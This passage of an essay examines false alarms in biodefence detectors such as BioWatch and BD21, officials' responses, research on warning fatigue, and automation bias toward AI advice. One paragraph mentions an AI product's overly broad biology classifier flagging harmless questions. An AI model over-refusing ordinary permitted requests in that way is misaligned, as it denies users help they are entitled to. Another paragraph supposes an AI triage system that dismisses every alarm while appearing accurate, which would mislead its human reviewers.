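McDonnell wanted to deploy BD21 quickly, and summed up the message to DHS scientists as "Don't let perfection be the enemy of good enough". DHS installed the first sensor in December 2018 without a public announcement, and McDonnell hoped to replace BioWatch within a couple of years. The new system was supposed to confirm a pathogen in under three hours for the same annual cost. McDonnell accepted that the test results raised concerns but expected DHS to solve the problems during the rollout.

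There is a serious argument for this. An attack could happen during testing, and BioWatch was slow and had gaps in its coverage. HSToday wrote in 2021 that time was "of the essence". An anomaly detector also needs readings from the places where it will operate, which a laboratory can't supply. Programme officials defended their "aggressive" schedule to GAO by saying that DHS had known about BioWatch's shortcomings for years. They also said they could keep the old system running if the new one failed.

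GAO's auditors based their reply largely on BioWatch's history. DHS had rushed the system into service and 12 years later still didn't know reliably what it could detect. GAO recommended that DHS find this out before paying for any upgrade, since otherwise nobody could tell what an upgrade would add. GAO also doubted that faster detection alone would save many lives, because that depends on how fast cities respond, which DHS largely can't control. Some of BioWatch's early supporters had lost faith in it too. Tom Ridge, who oversaw its installation as the first secretary of homeland security, told a conference in November 2018 that "none of us really believe" in it.

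If there is one attack every 50 years, the chance of an attack during a two-year delay for testing is 4%. In the Army's tests, the sensors detected fine viral particles in about 5% of attempts. If that were their sensitivity in use, deploying them early would have about a 0.2% chance of catching an attack that a delay would miss. Over the same two years, 9,000 sensors with one false alarm each a year would send responders out 18,000 times. Under the decision rule, early deployment would be justified only if catching the attack were worth more than nine million times the cost of a call-out. The sensors may do much better with other kinds of attack, but nobody could know whether they were good enough without more of the testing that the auditors wanted.

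The auditors' position also has a drawback, because a rule against deploying anything unproven favours whatever is already in place, even if that is unproven too. In May 2022, a month before DHS paused BD21, GAO noted that DHS had not yet acted on its recommendation to assess the readiness of the programme's critical technologies. BioWatch kept running throughout, although GAO still does not consider DHS to have fully met the intent of its 2015 recommendation.

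DHS can avoid much of this conflict by installing new sensors without acting on their alarms. Julie Brewer, a senior official in its research directorate, said in September 2026 that boxes in the New York subway usually held about 16 detection technologies under test, according to Wilkinson. The directorate is considering Austin, Miami and Seattle for more test sites. These trials collect readings from real places, and false alarms do almost no harm. DHS could then connect each sensor to the least disruptive response first, and to more disruptive ones only as its false-positive rate and sensitivity to simulated releases became clear.

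Deploying a classifier early is easiest to defend when the response to a flag does little harm and is easy to reverse. When Fable 5's overly broad biology classifier flagged a harmless question, the user usually still got an answer from a weaker model. If each flag had instead led to a ban or a call to the police, Anthropic would have needed a far more precise classifier before launch.

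## How people respond to repeated false alarms

Earlier alarms affect how officials respond to a new one, although the rule for when to act assumes they consider only how likely the alarm is to be real and what a response would achieve. After enough false alarms, officials may respond too slowly to a real attack, and reviewers may stop checking alarms carefully.

### The National Mall in 2005

On 24 September 2005, tens of thousands of people attended a book festival and an antiwar protest on the National Mall in Washington. BioWatch filters that collected air there until the next morning contained traces of the tularemia bacterium. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The biodefender that cries wolf* (2012), officials from the White House, DHS and other agencies debated for days whether to assume a false alarm and do nothing, or quarantine the Mall and urge visitors to get checked. Meanwhile,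 they decided not to alert doctors for fear of causing a panic.

Local health officials heard about the result on 30 September, according to CIDRAP's *Tularemia agent found in DC air, but no cases seen* (2005). Tularemia usually takes three to five days to cause symptoms, so most people infected that weekend would already have been ill. Their doctors would have had no reason to test for it, and many visitors had left the city. Nobody turned out to have the disease.

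The committee that evaluated BioWatch for the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council noted that the samples had not fully met the criteria for a BAR, BioWatch's formal alarm, and that local officials got the news from the CDC instead of DHS. A few days later, DHS's BioWatch administrator, Jeffrey Stiefel, told a seminar that a city that received a false warning would stop trusting the system. His worry was reasonable, but learning about a result days late also gave local officials a reason for distrust.

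### The Denver convention in 2008

The tularemia alarm at the Democratic convention in Denver reached Chris Lindley of Colorado's health department shortly before 9 a.m. on 28 August 2008. It came from a single collector the Secret Service had installed next to the television trucks outside the arena. The state's own collectors had no positive results, and hospitals had no unusual cases. The lack of patients was weak evidence of a false alarm, because people infected that week might not have had symptoms yet.

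Officials struggled to arrange more tests. Federal technicians were ready to take samples, but their protective suits might have caused a panic, and without suits they risked infection. Lindley decided that state workers would collect soil and water without conspicuous gear. No one on the national conference call would endorse the plan, and Lindley recalled that "everybody was frozen". The samples contained no pathogen, and at 3 p.m. Lindley told the other agencies that Colorado was closing the matter.

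Lindley and the state's chief medical officer, Ned Calonge, already distrusted BioWatch because a false alarm for *Brucella* had badly disrupted their department a couple of years earlier. Their distrust led them to the right answer, and they checked it before acting. But they took six hours to make the first decision, which is a long time.

### Why waiting for patients defeats the purpose

The Los Angeles Times found that, as of 2012, state and local officials had never ordered an evacuation or given out medicines because of a BioWatch alarm. Some officials told the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council committee that they would probably wait for sick patients before giving out medicines. The CDC likewise told White House aides that it would not rush medicines to a city until follow-up sampling had confirmed the alarm.

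BioWatch is meant to get medicines to people before they fall ill. If officials wait for patients to appear, the medicines go out at about the same time as they would have without BioWatch. The alarm might still help doctors recognise the first case sooner, but only if someone tells them about it. The CDC's condition preserves more of the benefit, though not much. The committee expected further data to take one or two days. BioWatch itself needs 12 to 36 hours, so confirmation would come 36 to 84 hours after the pathogen reached the filter. Many anthrax victims could be critically ill within 48 hours.

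The officials had good reasons for caution. None of the alarms had been real, and needless mass treatment can do harm. They also told the committee that they depend on the public's trust in an emergency and did not want to lose it over a false alarm. Their caution is harder to defend for an anthrax alarm, which would be much stronger evidence than one for tularemia.

### Do false alarms make the public ignore warnings?

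The cry-wolf effect is the loss of trust in warnings after repeated false alarms. In the 1980s the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with painful shocks and then cancelled the shocks. Each false alarm made the warnings less credible, according to the magazine Nautilus.

Researchers can use tornado warnings to test how people respond to repeated false alarms outside the laboratory, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false and the share varies from place to place. Forecasters call this share the false-alarm ratio. It equals one minus precision and differs from the false-positive rate.

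Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) analysed tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more, after adjusting for factors such as its strength and the length of the warning. But the data don't show how people responded to warnings, and places where tornadoes are hard to forecast may be deadlier for other reasons that the adjustments missed.

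In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned households within about a month of each of 17 storms or warnings and completed 804 interviews about what people had actually done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to take shelter. By the study's estimates, a ratio ten percentage points higher cut the odds of sheltering, compared with doing nothing, by about 39%.

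It is unclear how false alarms would have had this effect, because few of the people interviewed seemed to have noticed them. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. Their ratings also didn't predict whether they acted. The evidence is weaker than would be expected from 804 interviews, because only 11% of the households responded and everyone in a county had the same false-alarm ratio, so the comparison is between 17 counties.

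*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, in which a county's false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. Those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to say they had taken such action. The surveys were not timed to follow particular storms, so the answers depended more on memory. The average county ratio was about 87%, and roughly 30% of respondents lived where every recent warning had been false. Because so few counties had low ratios, the surveys may have missed an effect that appears when warnings are usually right.

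People may also fail to shelter for reasons unrelated to trust. For *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency* (2022), Demuth, Vickery and colleagues interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia in 2017. The survivors had followed the threat closely, but many had nowhere safe to go. Eleven of the dead were in two manufactured-home parks without storm shelters.

Given these studies, some cry-wolf effect is likely, but its size is very uncertain. The studies may also understate the effect for rare catastrophes. About a quarter of tornado warnings are followed by a tornado, and people can check the sky for themselves, but no BioWatch alarm has been followed by an attack.

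Carnation, a small town in Washington State, is a closer comparison. Its sirens falsely signalled a dam failure eight times in four years. The first time, in July 2020, residents jammed the roads trying to leave. The mayor, who drives to the evacuation site when the siren sounds, told Nautilus that nobody else comes. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. But the director of the town's senior centre said the alarms had left the centre better prepared.

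Even people who estimate the risk correctly may respond badly. Experiments that Lim and colleagues cite found that the share of alarms people respond to is proportional to how likely they think the danger is. Suppose one alarm in ten is real and, at those odds, every alarm is worth responding to. Someone who responds to only a random tenth of the alarms will, on average, ignore 90% of the real threats.

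### The prevalence effect

Reviewers can miss a threat even if they take every alarm seriously. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in artificial images of baggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners. One likely cause is that people who rarely find anything stop searching each image sooner.

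When threats are rarer, human reviewers miss a larger share of them, so the whole system's sensitivity falls along with its precision. Calculations about alarms usually treat sensitivity as independent of the base rate. Suppose a detector flags 90% of threats and reviewers then examine the alarms. With Wolfe's miss rates, the whole system would catch 84% of threats if half of the alarms were real, but only 63% if one in 100 were.

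The effect may be stronger at lower rates. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for illegal items in scanned bags. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers of the one-in-a-million detector described earlier would face a similarly low rate, since 0.1% of its alarms are real. Professional reviewers might do better than game players because they have more training and more at stake.

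### Fake threats in real luggage

Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When screeners spot the picture, they immediately learn that it was fake. Supervisors use the results to measure each screener's performance and assign more training to those who fall below a set standard.

Fake threats may also make screeners better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls. In the ordinary condition, 10% of the screens contained a T. Adding 50 screens with known targets to every 250 ordinary ones improved detection on the ordinary screens, with hardly any false alarms.

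A further experiment had students look for two targets, T and O. When all the added screens contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. A possible explanation comes from eye tracking in a third experiment, where students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often but did not examine more of each screen. A security team that planted only familiar attacks among its alerts might therefore get no better at detecting unfamiliar ones.

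The planted cases also have to be realistic. Airport screeners recognise some projected images as artificial, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, and others show weapons in places where a terrorist would be unlikely to put them. Planting cases is also not always the best use of reviewers' time. In the breast screening study *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people check each image.

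Adding fake threats could create considerable extra work when real threats are very rare. A team that reviews 1,000 alarms a week, almost all of them false, would have to add about 111 fake threats to raise the apparent share of real threats to 10%. That would increase its workload by 11%, which seems acceptable if the fakes are varied and the team has spare capacity. But security analysts who already have far more alerts than they can read would need their workload reduced first.

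### People who check an AI's work

An AI system can spare people some false alarms by examining the alarms first, as SecureBio's does with its wastewater flags. This creates automation bias, in which people accept a machine's answer despite evidence that it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, describes a study of 27 radiologists who rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

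| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers invented the suggestions, so the study measures trust in supposed AI advice and does not test a real product. Even so, experience gave only partial protection.

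Telling people that AI makes mistakes may help somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) reports experiments in which people classified images of cells. In one experiment, participants with simulated AI help misclassified about a third of the samples for which its advice was wrong, whether or not they had been told about AI errors. People without AI help misclassified 4% of the same samples. In a second phase, the group told about AI errors misclassified 15% of samples of this type, compared with 24% for the group that was not told, though individual results varied widely.

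When threats are rare, automation bias and distrust of alarms can both lead reviewers to miss a real attack. If one alarm in 1,000 is real, an AI system that dismissed every alarm would be right 99.9% of the time. A reviewer who checked 20 of its dismissals a day would see one mistake every 50 working days on average, and might not recognise it. The reviewer would learn to trust the dismissals, even though the system detected no threats. Testers could expose this quickly by planting threats, provided that they sent them through the AI system as well as to the reviewer.

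### Nuclear alarms that people rightly doubted

Distrusting an alarm is sometimes the right response. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had got into the live system. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another false warning. Both times, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket flames and reported five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would probably have involved far more than five missiles, though he later admitted he had been unsure. Acting on any of these alarms could have started a nuclear war, so it was right to demand very strong evidence. The American officers could also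 get independent evidence within minutes, while health officials may have to wait days.

### What would justify trust

Officials should trust an alarm as much as the evidence warrants, and they need information about the detector to do so. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council committee found that BioWatch had often failed to provide that information.

| What officials need | What the committee found |
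|---|---|
| Error rates for each test | DHS had not always given these to the laboratory directors who had to report alarms |
| The detector's limits | DHS had not always shared the tests' limits of detection, and was at first reluctant to tell local officials where the collectors were |
| Agreed actions for each level of alarm | Early plans did not properly account for the central role of local officials |
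| Exercises | DHS held some with cities, but needed to strengthen its relationships with them through training and exercises |
| A review after each alarm | The committee received one such review, written by Lindley, after a few dozen alarms |

Published error rates matter because no city has had enough alarms to estimate them alone. The 149 BioWatch alarms from 2003 to 2014 average about five for each of the 30 areas. Five false alarms in a row are statistically compatible with up to 45% of alarms being real, while 149 in a row lower that limit to about 2%. An official who has seen only five can't tell whether to be mildly or extremely sceptical. DHS should also publish separate rates for each pathogen, because they differ so much.

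DHS often kept its alarms secret. When collectors in Houston detected tularemia in October 2003, the department told the city's health director, Mary desVignes-Kendrick, not to tell doctors what she was looking for. The secrecy made it harder to check whether anyone was ill, which would have been one of the best ways to test the alarm. According to the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), openness from agencies can reduce scepticism and increase trust in the message and its source. There are good reasons to keep some details from attackers, but the committee suggested security clearances for health officials who need to know those details.

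Agreeing in advance on what to do helps officials respond to an alarm without overreacting. During the 2002 Winter Olympics in Utah, a sample from Salt Lake City's airport tested positive for anthrax four times. Governor Mike Leavitt put hazardous-materials crews on standby, without sirens or visible protective gear, and waited for a final round of tests. The results were negative, and the alarm ended about three and a half hours after it began. Leavitt had to work out this response that night. A plan could have specified beforehand who should stand by, who could close the airport and how long to wait.

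In its May 2026 paper, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposes a plan called MetaBridge for responding to detections from metagenomic sequencing. Each detection would get a level of concern tied to a set of actions. The plan would specify who must be told, who has authority to act and how quickly. Officials would have plain-language templates for explaining a detection to the public, including one that turned out to be an error. Officials would practise together before the first real detection, and the federal government would pay for a mandatory review after each event.

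These are sensible responses to what went wrong on the Mall and in Denver, but there is little direct evidence that they would work. The paper relies on interviews and past failures, including the 2025 alarm over a laboratory contaminant. Its main example of success is PulseNet, an American network that sequences bacteria from people with food poisoning. It introduced sequencing gradually, with standard methods and trained staff, and the paper credits this approach with preventing an estimated 270,000 illnesses a year. That figure doesn't separate the effect of the procedures from that of the sequencing. Food poisoning is also common, so PulseNet's staff get constant practice and soon learn when they are wrong.

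Researchers could test MetaBridge without waiting for an attack by giving teams of health officials a series of realistic reports and letting only half of the teams use the plan. Most of the reports would be false alarms caused by contaminants or harmless relatives of pathogens, and a few would be simulated outbreaks. The researchers should count missed outbreaks as well as the time spent on false alarms, because a plan that only helped officials dismiss alarms faster could make them more likely to miss a real outbreak.
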